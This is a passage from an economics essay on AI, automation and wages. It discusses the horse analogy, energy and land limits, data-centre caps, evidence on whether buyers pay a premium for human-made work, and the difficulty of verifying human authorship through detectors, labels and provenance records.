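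How far wages would fall is much less certain. Korinek and Suh calculate a low wage after full automation by changing one number in a standard formula and holding another constant. Trammell objects, showing that holding a different number constant could give almost any wage. Korinek and Suh's model is better evidence that wages could fall early and abruptly than that they would end up below subsistence.

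### What happened to the horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which had seemed safe from technology for most of the nineteenth century. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the railroad and the telegraph spread (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, 2015). The engine then replaced them, and their number fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to the US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

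Horses kept a comparative advantage. In 1956 about a third of farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day of farm work. Many of the remaining animals were in the South, where a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor. But two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules did so on fewer than 10 days that year, and they had to feed the animals all year.

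Slaughter appears to explain only part of the decline in farm horses, although people who tell this story often say the horses went to the glue factory. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms. The share reached 49 percent in 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. The rest of the decline presumably came mainly from farmers not replacing animals that died.

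In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith notes that feed got cheaper over this period. But city land for stables and the time of the people who looked after the horses became too valuable to spend on them. This part of the analogy carries over to human workers. Horses could still do useful work, but people stopped keeping them because that work was worth less than their upkeep.

The analogy with horses is weaker on what happens next. Horses couldn't own property, and their owners decided whether to feed them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt. People are also customers, and an economy run for their benefit has a reason to produce food and houses even when it doesn't need their labor. An economy run by horse owners had no such reason to produce hay. But customers need money, and if they don't get it from wages, they have to get it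 from property or from other people.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of any known society owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth, or about a tenth of an equal share each on average. In the example with 100 plots, a tenth of a plot would just about make up for the fall in wages. But the average includes many people who own nothing, and much of the wealth people do have isn't in land, so those without enough land would depend on votes to make up the loss.

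### Watts and acres

A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, or 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, but people use much more energy than that to live. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (International Energy Agency, 2026) equates 13 exajoules with 3 percent of the world's annual final energy consumption, which implies about 1,700 watts per person across homes, transport, farms and factories.

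| | Average power per person (watts) |
|---|---|
| Food for one body | 100 |
| All final energy use | 1,700 |
| Data centers in 2025 | 7 |
| Data centers in 2030, as projected | 13 |
| Sunlight striking the Earth | 21,000,000 |

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That was about 1.7 percent of world consumption, which *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (IEA, 2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. According to the US Department of Energy, Earth receives 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than 10,000 times the world's energy use.

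Data centers are now limited mostly by things that people can make more of. The IEA lists slow grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and memory for AI chips, and it expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. These bottlenecks slow the growth of AI, so for now they probably protect wages more than they threaten them. Investors don't seem to expect a general energy shortage. The IEA found that the AI boom has lifted the shares of companies that make turbines and electrical equipment, but not those of the energy sector as a whole.

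Electricity bills are a more immediate worry, at least near large data centers. According to Smith, data centers already use more than 7 percent of US electricity. The IEA says they can raise prices where supply is tight, but can lower them where there is spare capacity by spreading the cost of the grid over more sales.

Energy itself would run short only after enormous growth. One percent of the sunlight striking the Earth is about 30,000 times the power data centers use today, before losses in the air or the solar panels. But exponential growth can bring demand to that level within a lifetime. Data-center demand grew by 17 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 66 years. At 50 percent a year, the rate for data centers that specialize in AI, it would take about 25.

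Land could become a problem sooner than energy, because growing food takes so much of it. Suppose feeding one person takes 2,000 square meters of farmland, and solar panels on that land would average 10 watts per square meter. The field could then supply 20,000 watts, enough for 200 machines that each use 100 watts, about as much as a human body. If each machine did one person's work, a farm worker could hardly outbid the machines' owners for the field. For now, chips and panels cost too much for this to happen. Machines can also run in deserts and other places where nobody wants to live or farm, which should delay the competition for good land, though perhaps not for sites near cities.

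### Capping what machines can use

Markets have priced people out of necessities before. Smith gives the example of cash crops in India in the late 1800s, which some historians think worsened a famine that killed millions. Smith favors limiting data centers' land and energy to prevent something similar, as well as to keep compute scarce.

The case for limiting the energy that goes to data centers is stronger if compute won't stay scarce by itself. Smith had hoped that the rising cost of chip factories would keep it scarce. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a 2024 email exchange, Newman asked why rising costs would stop anyone from building more factories of the previous generation, and Smith accepted the point. Newman also asked why anyone in an economy focused on growth would feed inefficient human workers at all when farmland could be turned into solar farms. Smith replied that governments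 could prevent this with "one simple super-regulation", the limit on data centers' energy. As an alternative, he suggested nationalizing natural resources and paying everyone a dividend.

Some governments and voters are now limiting data centers, though for other reasons. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large new data centers, those that need more than 50 megawatts, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stringent regulations is on its way to the governor. Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by early November and favored tighter controls in 46 of them, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). They mostly object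 to the electricity and water that data centers use, their noise, and the cost of new infrastructure.

In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026), Smith still favors limits in the long run, but warns that widespread bans now would cut off the main source of US growth, cost many people their jobs and damage their retirement savings. Bans in a few states would matter much less, because data centers would move elsewhere. These bans also wouldn't do much for wages, because workers in those states would still compete with AI running in other places. To keep compute scarce, a cap would have to cover most of the world.

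Even a worldwide cap would greatly reduce output. In the example with 100 plots, suppose a law stops more machines from being added once there are 1,000 effective workers, instead of 10,000. The daily wage is then 0.35 baskets instead of 0.18, and all 100 people together earn about 18 baskets more. But output is about 500 baskets instead of 2,500. Landowners lose about 600 baskets in rent, and the owners of machines lose about 1,400, although they save the cost of building the extra machines. Anyone who would have shared in that income through a pension or a tax-funded service loses too. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, slower automation can bring workers significant gains, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

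Without the cap, a tax of 0.7 percent of output would give the workers the same 18 baskets. The cap also makes land five times cheaper to rent. Compensating workers for that as well would bring the tax to about 6 percent of output, still far less than the 80 percent lost under the cap. The cap makes more sense for people who doubt that the owners of land and machines would keep paying the tax once they no longer needed workers.

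## Will people pay more because a human did the work?

When a machine can replace a worker, the worker's pay depends on what the machine costs. But sometimes buyers want a good or service partly because a person provides it, and no machine can supply that at any price. Trammell calls these human-intrinsic goods. No matter how cheap compute became, it would not cap what people could earn by providing them.

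Susskind distinguishes the outcome of a task, such as a diagnosis, from the process that leads to it. A dying person who wants another person to understand what they are going through cares about the process. Susskind thinks people often confuse the outcome with the process. Shoppers used to deal with friendly cashiers, and taxpayers with friendly accountants, because they had no other way to pay for groceries or file a tax return. Many switched to checkout machines and tax software as soon as they could. So customers may not want human contact even if a job has always involved it.

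### Reasons to care who did it

One reason people may pay more is that human authorship can be part of a work's beauty. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. The economist Adam Ozimek, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, gives the example of a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it looked just like a real Picasso. But the forger was presumably human too, and the owner had paid for a work by Picasso, so we can infer little from the example about how much more buyers would pay an unknown painter than a machine.

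People also value human work as an achievement, which is why they still watch races that a motorcycle would win. Their judgments of achievement can differ from their judgments of beauty. According to *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026), people get more credit for an AI image if they made it with a personalized system, but viewers don't find the image any more beautiful.

Susskind divides empathy into understanding what someone feels and feeling it with them. Machines are already good at understanding, at least judging by their words. To share a feeling, a machine would need feelings of its own, and Susskind sees no progress toward that. The difference matters only to people who want somebody to share their feelings, since those who just want good advice can get it from a machine.

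Finally, people may want something because others can't have it. Human work can be exclusive because a person can only do so much in a day, whereas anyone with enough compute can copy what an AI made. But beach houses and rare stamps can be exclusive too, so people who want exclusivity won't necessarily choose human work.

### The same work under two labels

To find out whether buyers care how something was made, psychologists ask people to rate the same work, telling some that a person made it and others that an AI did. Any difference between the two groups' ratings must come from the label.

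The largest set of these experiments concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. The researchers tried poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and stories about people, aliens, animals and robots. According to PsyPost, none of these changes consistently reduced the penalty.

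Experiments on empathy show the same thing. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People found identical AI-written messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had sent them. The difference came mainly from messages that emphasized shared emotion and care, which fits Susskind's distinction. If people cared only about being understood, the label should have mattered as much for messages that expressed only understanding.

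In music, labeling may raise the value of human work more than it lowers the value of AI work. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared three groups totaling 178 listeners. Those who thought they were hearing soundtracks gave an average liking score of 3.15, compared with 2.87 for those who thought the music was AI-generated and 2.89 for those who were told nothing. MIT Sloan described a similar pattern in 2023, when people favored content they knew was human-made but showed no aversion to AI content. If that is right, work of unknown origin earns no premium, and human workers have to convince buyers that they did it.

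Human workers may also have to convince buyers that they worked without AI. In the writing experiments, the penalty applied to people who had used AI as an assistant. In the empathy studies, participants who suspected that AI had helped with a human's message found the message less supportive, even though nobody had suggested this to them. A therapist or novelist who used AI to keep up with AI competitors could remove customers' reason for choosing a person.

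### From ratings to money

People may rate a work lower without paying less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it was by an AI. The researchers stopped everyone partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers then drew a price at random and charged it to anyone who had offered at least that much.

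Readers who knew about the AI thought the story less authentic and less worthy of publication. They rated its overall quality 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. But both groups offered about 18 cents on average for the ending, with a difference of 0.2 cents. Even among the roughly 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, or would have paid less for AI writing, there was no real difference in offers.

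The study has limits. The sums were tiny, and people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. Some might never have started an AI story in a bookshop. They also made their offers in private, where paying for human work couldn't impress anyone. Still, the results are a reason not to treat ratings as evidence of what people will pay.

People choose comfort from a human somewhat more often than from an AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. Participants then took a message from a deck labeled "human" or one labeled "AI", and the labels were accurate. Across four studies with 691 people, they chose the human deck about 60 percent of the time, yet they rated the messages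 they got from the AI deck higher. Those ratings may somewhat overstate the AI's advantage, since people presumably chose it when they were most open to it.

Both decks were free and immediate. In studies by Rubin and colleagues, however, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Willingness to wait is a stronger sign of demand than a rating, though waiting for a message is a much smaller sacrifice than paying somebody's wages.

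The best evidence involving money concerns exclusivity. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarasz (2023) gave 118 people $15 each and let them bid for a custom T-shirt that was hard to get elsewhere. In some sessions everyone could bid. In others the experimenter rolled a die and barred between one and three people in the room. There were enough shirts for everyone, so barring some people didn't improve or reduce the others' chances of getting one. The median bid was still $5 when some people were barred, compared with $2.50 when everyone could bid.

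In a second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a single shirt. Barring people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, a lot when the average across all the auctions was $1.41. Barring the people who wanted the shirt least had much less effect. Imas and Madarasz conclude that people enjoy owning something that somebody else wants more than they do and can't have.

The T-shirt experiments did not compare human work with machine work, and a company run entirely by AI could also turn customers away at random. The evidence about human work comes from auctions of art prints that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that a human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-generated print gained 21 percent. Imas thinks bidders saw anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies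 the seller said there were.

These figures are the premiums for exclusivity, and the premium for human work is the gap between them. If a human-made print and an AI-made one would each sell for $100 as one of many copies, the human-made print would sell for $144 as the only copy and the AI-made one for $121, a difference of 19 percent. Imas's summary doesn't give the sample size or the starting bids, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. The exclusivity premium for AI art might also rise if the seller could prove that nobody would ever make another copy.

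### When nobody knows

People often prefer AI work to human work when neither is labeled. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones humans had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers of all 11,123 participants. The median participant got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The two pictures most often named as favorites were both AI-generated.

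People also judged their favorite picture to be human-made 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for everyone else judging the same pictures. This gap appeared for both AI and human pictures. Perhaps people enjoy a picture more once they decide that a person made it, or perhaps they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47 percent still chose an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60 percent of those who liked AI art most. In every group, between a third and two fifths chose an AI picture and believed a human had made it.

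A music study with a much smaller sample supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 51 percent of listeners' preferences were for AI music and 43 percent for human music. But 32 of the 34 people who preferred the AI's calm piece thought a person had composed it.

AI does well even against people whose job is to be caring. In an earlier study that Wenger and colleagues describe, medical professionals compared doctors' answers to patients' questions with an AI's, without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI's in 79 percent of 585 cases. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found that readers rated AI messages as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which messages came from an AI. An AI label therefore doesn't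 always cancel an advantage in quality. In another study that the paper discusses, AI messages were better at making people feel heard, but the label offset that advantage, so people who knew the source felt about equally heard by both.

AI pictures can attract higher bids than human-made ones. *The Creativity of AI* commissioned drawings from artists, had an image generator make versions of them, and auctioned both. Participants rated the AI drawings as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes.

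### What customers have done

Some markets have let customers choose between people and machines for decades, far longer than the few minutes an experiment lasts. Ozimek's first example is the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It played music from holes in a roll of paper, and its owner only had to pump the pedals. Player pianos have almost disappeared, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. The United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850.

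A commenter on the Economic Innovation Group's site objected that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. That is roughly one musician for every 950 people in 1900 and one for every 1,700 today, although people are far richer now and could afford more live music. Ozimek's article doesn't give musicians' pay or their share of the economy, which another commenter asked about, so we can't tell from the headcount whether music has become a better or a worse living. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell puts human performers' share of all spending at about zero.

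Recorded music was the competitor that took most of the work. Sound films put cinema musicians out of a job after 1927, despite an expensive union-backed campaign against "canned music". But a recording still has a human performer, and listeners who accepted recordings may or may not be as willing to accept music with no human performer at all. Recordings are closer to the case of copying Lionel Messi, since they let one good pianist do the work of thousands.

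Chess is a clearer test, because machines play the same game better than people do. In 1997, after a computer beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still pay to watch people play. People did, and by 2022 the game was more popular than it had been for fifty years. Fans care so much about the players being human that scandals break out when one player accuses another of using a hidden device, as the Economic Innovation Group's podcast *AI and the Human Touch* (2026) points out. Kasparov had hoped that teams of people and machines would outplay machines alone, but people soon had nothing to add. Contests between humans survived in chess because people come to see the contest itself. Few players make a good living from it, though, because most fans want to watch only the best.

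Restaurants are a more typical part of the economy. Since 2013 customers at some chains have been able to order and pay on a tablet, but the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek notes that at Olive Garden, where diners can do everything on the tablet, a waiter still greets them and checks on them during the meal. More expensive restaurants use fewer tablets and more staff. This suggests diners value the attention, but restaurants would need waiters even if nobody enjoyed talking to them, because a tablet can't carry plates. Once robots can serve a table well, the number of waiters will be much better evidence of whether diners value human service.

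According to Imas, Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credits handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats with getting customers to stay longer. It is hard to know how much the baristas themselves contributed. Customers may have come back for the seats, or because more staff meant a shorter wait, and an automated shop could also offer comfortable seats and short waits.

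In other services, customers have chosen to do without a human. Ozimek notes that the country still has 3.2 million cashiers despite self-checkout, but many shoppers scan their own groceries, even when a cashier would do it at the same price, to avoid standing in line or making conversation. Only 67,500 travel agents remain now that people can book online. In San Francisco, many passengers choose a driverless Waymo over an Uber or Lyft, and some have paid more to do so. The absence of a driver can be an advantage for passengers who want to ride in peace.

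Auctions of AI art have had mixed results. A portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at Sotheby's in 2024 for over $1 million, when the auction house had expected at most $180,000 (Fortune, 2024). At Christie's sale of AI art the next year, 14 of the 34 lots failed to sell or went for less than the minimum estimate, according to AFP's *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* (2025). The sale made $728,784 in total, and *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) gives the highest price as $277,200, for a work by the well-known artist Refik Anadol. Buyers at these sales were usually paying for the work of a human artist who had used AI. Even the robot was the project of a gallery owner, Aidan Meller. Sotheby's sold its portrait as the first work by a humanoid robot to come to auction, and the hundredth such work would probably sell for much less.

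### Would the premium survive superintelligence?

Most of these experiments offer human and AI work at the same price, or at no price. Superintelligence would make AI work very cheap, which changes how much a given preference for human work would benefit a human worker.

Suppose a buyer values a human-made print at $60 and an equally good machine-made one at $50. If the machine-made print costs $40, the artist can charge up to $50, because the buyer comes out $10 ahead either way. If the machine-made print drops to $1, the buyer comes out $49 ahead by choosing it, so the artist can charge no more than $11. The buyer will still pay $10 extra for human work, but the artist earns much less because the machine-made print that the $10 is added to is now so cheap.

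How much extra people would pay for a human matters more than how many people prefer one. If a human therapist needs $50 an hour to live and an AI therapist costs ten cents an hour, clients must value having a human at $49.90 an hour or more, before accounting for any difference in skill. People choose a human about 60 percent of the time when both are free, but that doesn't show how many would pay the difference. Richer clients might pay it easily, depending on what else they could buy.

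Machines would also get better, and a large enough difference in quality could outweigh a slight preference for a human. The AI in these studies was mostly of the GPT-4 generation, and people often preferred its work when they didn't know an AI had made it. A far more capable system could presumably widen the gap in quality, and nothing suggests that the penalty for the AI label would grow as much.

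How much better machines reduce the demand for human work depends on why people want a human. They do little to reduce the appeal of human achievement, as in chess, where people still follow human players even though computers play better. Exclusivity is a less secure reason, because a superintelligence could make a single object for one buyer and then destroy the design. The demand for human empathy depends largely on what people believe machines can feel. If people came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that an AI shared their grief, human listeners would lose an advantage that better wording from the AI could not have removed.

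### People who grow up with it

All these results come from people who grew up before AI could write a decent poem, so their tastes may not last. Hardly anyone who goes to the cinema today has ever wanted a live orchestra, though many musicians thought audiences would miss it when sound films arrived. Susskind suggests that listeners might even come to prefer machine-made music, out of awe at a system that can draw on the experience of all humanity instead of one composer's.

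The evidence on age is limited. Abel and Johnson found that the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with readers' age or their familiarity with AI. In two of the four studies by Wenger and colleagues, the participants were students with an average age of about 19, and they also preferred human empathy. But those students were already in their teens when ChatGPT came out. Children who have confided in an AI since they learned to talk may feel differently, and no one can test them as adults for years.

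Familiarity with machine-made work could also favor human workers, because human work might stand out more if nearly everything else came from machines. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people saw more creative value in a picture labeled as human-made when they compared it with AI art than when they compared it with other human art. The Arts and Crafts movement, which prized handmade goods, began as a reaction to factory production.

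Tastes will probably change at different speeds. The preference for a human listener seems especially likely to fade, because it rests partly on a belief that machines don't care. Children who grow up with kind and patient machines may stop believing that. The appeal of sport should last longer, since a child can be very fond of a robot and still want to know who is the fastest in the class.

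## How could a buyer know that a human did the work?

A taste for human work helps human workers only if buyers can tell which work is human. They mostly can't tell by looking, so anyone selling machine-made work can charge the premium for human work by lying about who made it.

The economist George Akerlof described where this can lead in a 1970 article about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they leave the market, the average car is worse, so the price falls further.

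Suppose buyers value a human-made item at 100 and a machine-made one at 20. One hundred human makers each offer one item, at costs spread evenly between 40 and 90. Forgers, whose costs are close to zero, offer another 100 items with the same "human-made" label. Half the labels are false, so buyers pay only 60, and the makers whose costs exceed 60 leave.

| Human-made items | Fakes | What buyers will pay | Makers who can cover their costs |
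|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 100 | 43 | 6 |
| 6 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Nobody sells human work any more, even though buyers would pay 100 for it and some makers could supply it for 40. A maker with costs of 90 could stay in business only if at least seven in eight "human-made" labels were true.

Someone who buys a bad car finds out when it soon breaks down, but someone who reads an AI-written novel sold as human work may never find out. This can delay the market's collapse, because buyers keep paying while they underestimate the number of fakes. It also means that honest makers can't win buyers back just by doing good work.

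A good test may not solve the problem either, because fakes cost so little to make that forgers can simply submit more of them. If they submit 10,000 fakes instead of 100, a test that catches 99 percent still lets 100 through, and buyers are back to paying 60. The result therefore depends on how many fakes each forger can submit as well as the share the test catches.

### Detectors and drafts

Book publishing has had the most trouble so far verifying that a human did the work. AI-generated books dominate the bestseller lists in some categories on Amazon and elsewhere, according to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from the AI writing software company Entangled Text, reports that Coral Hart has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names and that Hart advises other authors not to disclose their AI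 use. Researchers rarely disclose theirs either. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) cites a review of 200 articles that found only two declarations of AI use.

Software that claims to detect AI writing varies widely in accuracy. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Pangram scored all ten as 0 percent AI, and Originality.ai gave none more than 1 percent. Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71 percent or higher, and ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66 percent. Because people wrote all the articles, the test measured only false alarms and doesn't show how much AI writing the two best detectors miss. A forger can also run a text through the same detector and keep revising until it passes, which a superintelligence could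 do very quickly.

When a detector raises suspicion, authors turn to their drafts, but these may not settle the question. In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages, but his agency said it could no longer substantiate what it had been told about AI use. Another debut novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, showed her agent eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes. The agent still saw "a significant question-mark" over the novel, according to a letter that Kathleen Schmidt posted. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens denies using AI.

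In a third case, the key evidence came from the author's working files. The Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, dropped a bestselling first novel by Thélyson Orélien from its longlist in September, although detectors disagreed about the book. Orélien denied using AI, and his French publisher, which had reportedly paid 300,000 euros for the rights, expressed "absolute trust" in him (Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*). The following month, outside experts found traces of AI tools in the metadata of some of the files, and his Quebec publisher cut ties with him. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Chauvin, 2026) adds that he could produce no drafts from before autumn 2025. The traces are good evidence that he used AI tools, which he had denied, but they don't show how much of the novel the tools wrote.

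Evidence like this mostly catches careless forgers. One who planned ahead could delete the metadata and ask an AI for eleven drafts with false starts and second thoughts. A robot could fill in the notebook. Once AI can do this cheaply, records that an author hands over afterward won't prove much.

Reputation may work better, because a well-known author has a career to lose and may have published good books before AI could write them. But newcomers have no such record, and all three of these authors were selling first novels. A market that relied on reputation might protect today's established writers and make it very hard for new writers to enter.

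### Labels that rest on a promise

Several writers' organizations now let authors put a "Human Authored" label on their books. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild doesn't vet the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test. Instead, authors prove their identity and sign a legal agreement. The Guild gives each title a number that readers can look up, and it can sue anyone who misuses the label. The Guild points out that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original.

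The threat of a lawsuit deters people only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. If a false label adds $5,000 to a book's earnings and the penalty is $50,000, lying pays whenever that chance is below 10 percent. Better AI would probably lower the chance of getting caught. The identity check may be more useful, because it helps the Authors Guild enforce its normal limit of ten titles per author each year. Without the check, someone with 21 pen names could register 210 titles a year.

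Uptake is growing but small. Guild members had put the label on thousands of books by March 2026. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) counts more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in the British scheme's first six months. Canada's scheme opened in November and had close to a hundred authors by the next morning, according to one of its organizers, who writes as The Book (and Bird) Room. The organizer's *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026) describes an author's declaration as a promise rather than proof, and nobody knows how many of these declarations are false.

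A British company, Books By People, does look at each book. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a short review of the author's account of writing the book, the manuscript's history, and the style of the text. Readers can scan a code to check the certificate. Five publishers have joined, and the first labeled books are due by the end of 2026, according to 中央社's *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The UK government has approved the scheme's rules, but it doesn't check the books. The review is harder to cheat than a signature, but it depends heavily on the kind of records an AI could fake.

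The US radio company iHeartMedia promises listeners "guaranteed human" programming, while the streaming service Deezer uses a detector to label AI tracks. The disadvantage of labeling AI work is that listeners will assume a human made any track the detector misses. In 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown attracted about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its profile acknowledged that the music was made with AI.

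### Records made during the work

A record is harder to fake if a trusted device makes it during the work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for such records. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a note to each file listing how the file was made and edited, and whether AI was involved. It calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the note and code with a secret key. If someone later changes the file, the code no longer matches, and they can't sign a new one without the key.

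Signed notes about a file's origin can't prove that a human made it. Many websites strip the notes out, and screenshots don't preserve them, so a buyer can infer very little from a missing note. Someone can also point a signing camera at an AI image on a screen and get a genuine signature. The cameras can have flaws too. In 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken, and Nikon withdrew its certificates. Text is even harder to verify, because a writing program that records every keystroke can't distinguish an author composing a sentence from one copying it off a phone.

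Another approach is to prove that an account belongs to a real person. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital credential, which they can use without revealing their name. This stops a forger from inventing many fake authors, but a real person can still post AI work or sell the credential to someone who will. People were already selling such accounts in 2023. Proof of personhood is therefore most useful for enforcing limits like the Guild's ten titles a year.

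### How much of the work has to be human?

Even with a perfect record of how a book was made, a buyer would need a rule for what counts as human work. Most schemes apply their rules to the text. The Guild allows authors to use AI to correct spelling and grammar, but not to rewrite full sentences. Authors can also use AI to generate a title or an index, but they can't put the label on an AI-generated cover.

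The schemes differ on how much AI can help plan a book. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows AI for research, brainstorming and outlining, as long as it doesn't generate text. The Guild's announcement in March used similar words, but the Guild's FAQ is stricter. It permits AI outlining only "at a very high level" and treats AI-developed characters and plots as against the spirit of the label. A novelist who wrote every word of a story that an AI had plotted could probably use the Canadian label, though many readers would feel cheated.

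If the label is defined loosely, the lemons problem returns even when every book is labeled honestly. Suppose readers value a wholly human novel at 100 and one with an AI plot at 70. If half the labeled books are of each kind and readers can't tell them apart, they will pay 85 for any of them, and an author who works months longer to avoid using AI earns nothing extra. More authors will then use as much AI as the rules allow. A strict definition would prevent this only if someone could enforce it, but a conversation with an AI about the plot leaves no trace in the finished text. Having several labels, as food does, would help, but each would need its own checks.

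### Could AI do the inspecting?

Whether an aligned AI would help a forger depends on whose interests it serves. An AI that served only its user would help. One that also considered the buyer's interests would refuse to invent eleven drafts for an author to show a publisher. But it couldn't refuse every request for a short story, and it couldn't control whose name the user later put on the story. Refusals would also have to be nearly universal to work, because a single capable system that agreed to forge could supply the whole market.

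Aligned AI would be more useful as a witness. With the author's permission, it could watch the whole process, report only whether a person had done the work, and then delete the recording. This could cost pennies, and the AI would stay attentive and refuse bribes. The author would have to accept thorough surveillance, because an AI that monitored only the keyboard would miss someone copying text from a phone. Buyers would also need to know that the report came from an honest AI and not an imitation.

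Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are skeptical of using AI to check AI, because systems with the same blind spots can give false confidence. They expect human checking to become the scarce input in the economy as AI output grows, which would make reliable records of origin and insurance against errors more valuable. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as AI takes over the junior jobs where people learn to recognize mistakes. Their argument is mostly about whether AI has done a task correctly. If AI were reliably honest and better than people at inspection, most of the reason to hire human inspectors would disappear.

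Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among emerging jobs. They may do well for some years, but certifying seems unlikely to employ many people in the long run. As with a diagnosis, buyers mostly want a certificate to be correct, and few would pay extra for a human to issue it. Someone might still have to take legal responsibility for a false certificate, but one person can do that for many books. The Guild says it needs at least one staff member to watch for misuse of a label already on thousands of titles.

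### Work that carries its own proof

Buyers don't need a certificate if they are in the room. A concert audience can see the pianist's hands, and a patient knows that a nurse stayed for an hour. Some cheating is still possible, since a singer can mime and a therapist can repeat lines that an AI supplies through an earpiece. But the therapist's time and company are real even if the words come from an AI, and for many clients they are much of what they pay for. Live performance and in-person care are the safest forms of human work, though robots that could pass for people up close would weaken this kind of proof. A live video call no longer offers the same proof, because AI can generate a convincing face and voice.

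Handmade objects fall in between. A visitor to a pottery can watch a bowl take shape and come back for it after the firing, but someone buying from a shop in another city has only the potter's word. Buyers of text, images and recordings have to rely almost entirely on institutions, such as publishers, labels and makers of signing devices, which will have to keep improving as forgeries improve.

How buyers verify human work affects how many people can earn a living from it. A few stars supply most recordings, and they could easily afford checks that a human made them. A pianist in a hotel bar needs no certificate because the audience can see them play, and every bar that wants live music has to hire somebody.

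## Will spending shift toward human work as machines make everything else cheap?

A preference for human work creates many jobs only if people spend a lot of money on that work. As machines make other things cheap, people will have money left over. Some economists expect much of it to go to teachers, nurses, cooks and musicians, while others expect it to go to machine-made things that nobody has invented yet.

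### From farms to factories to services

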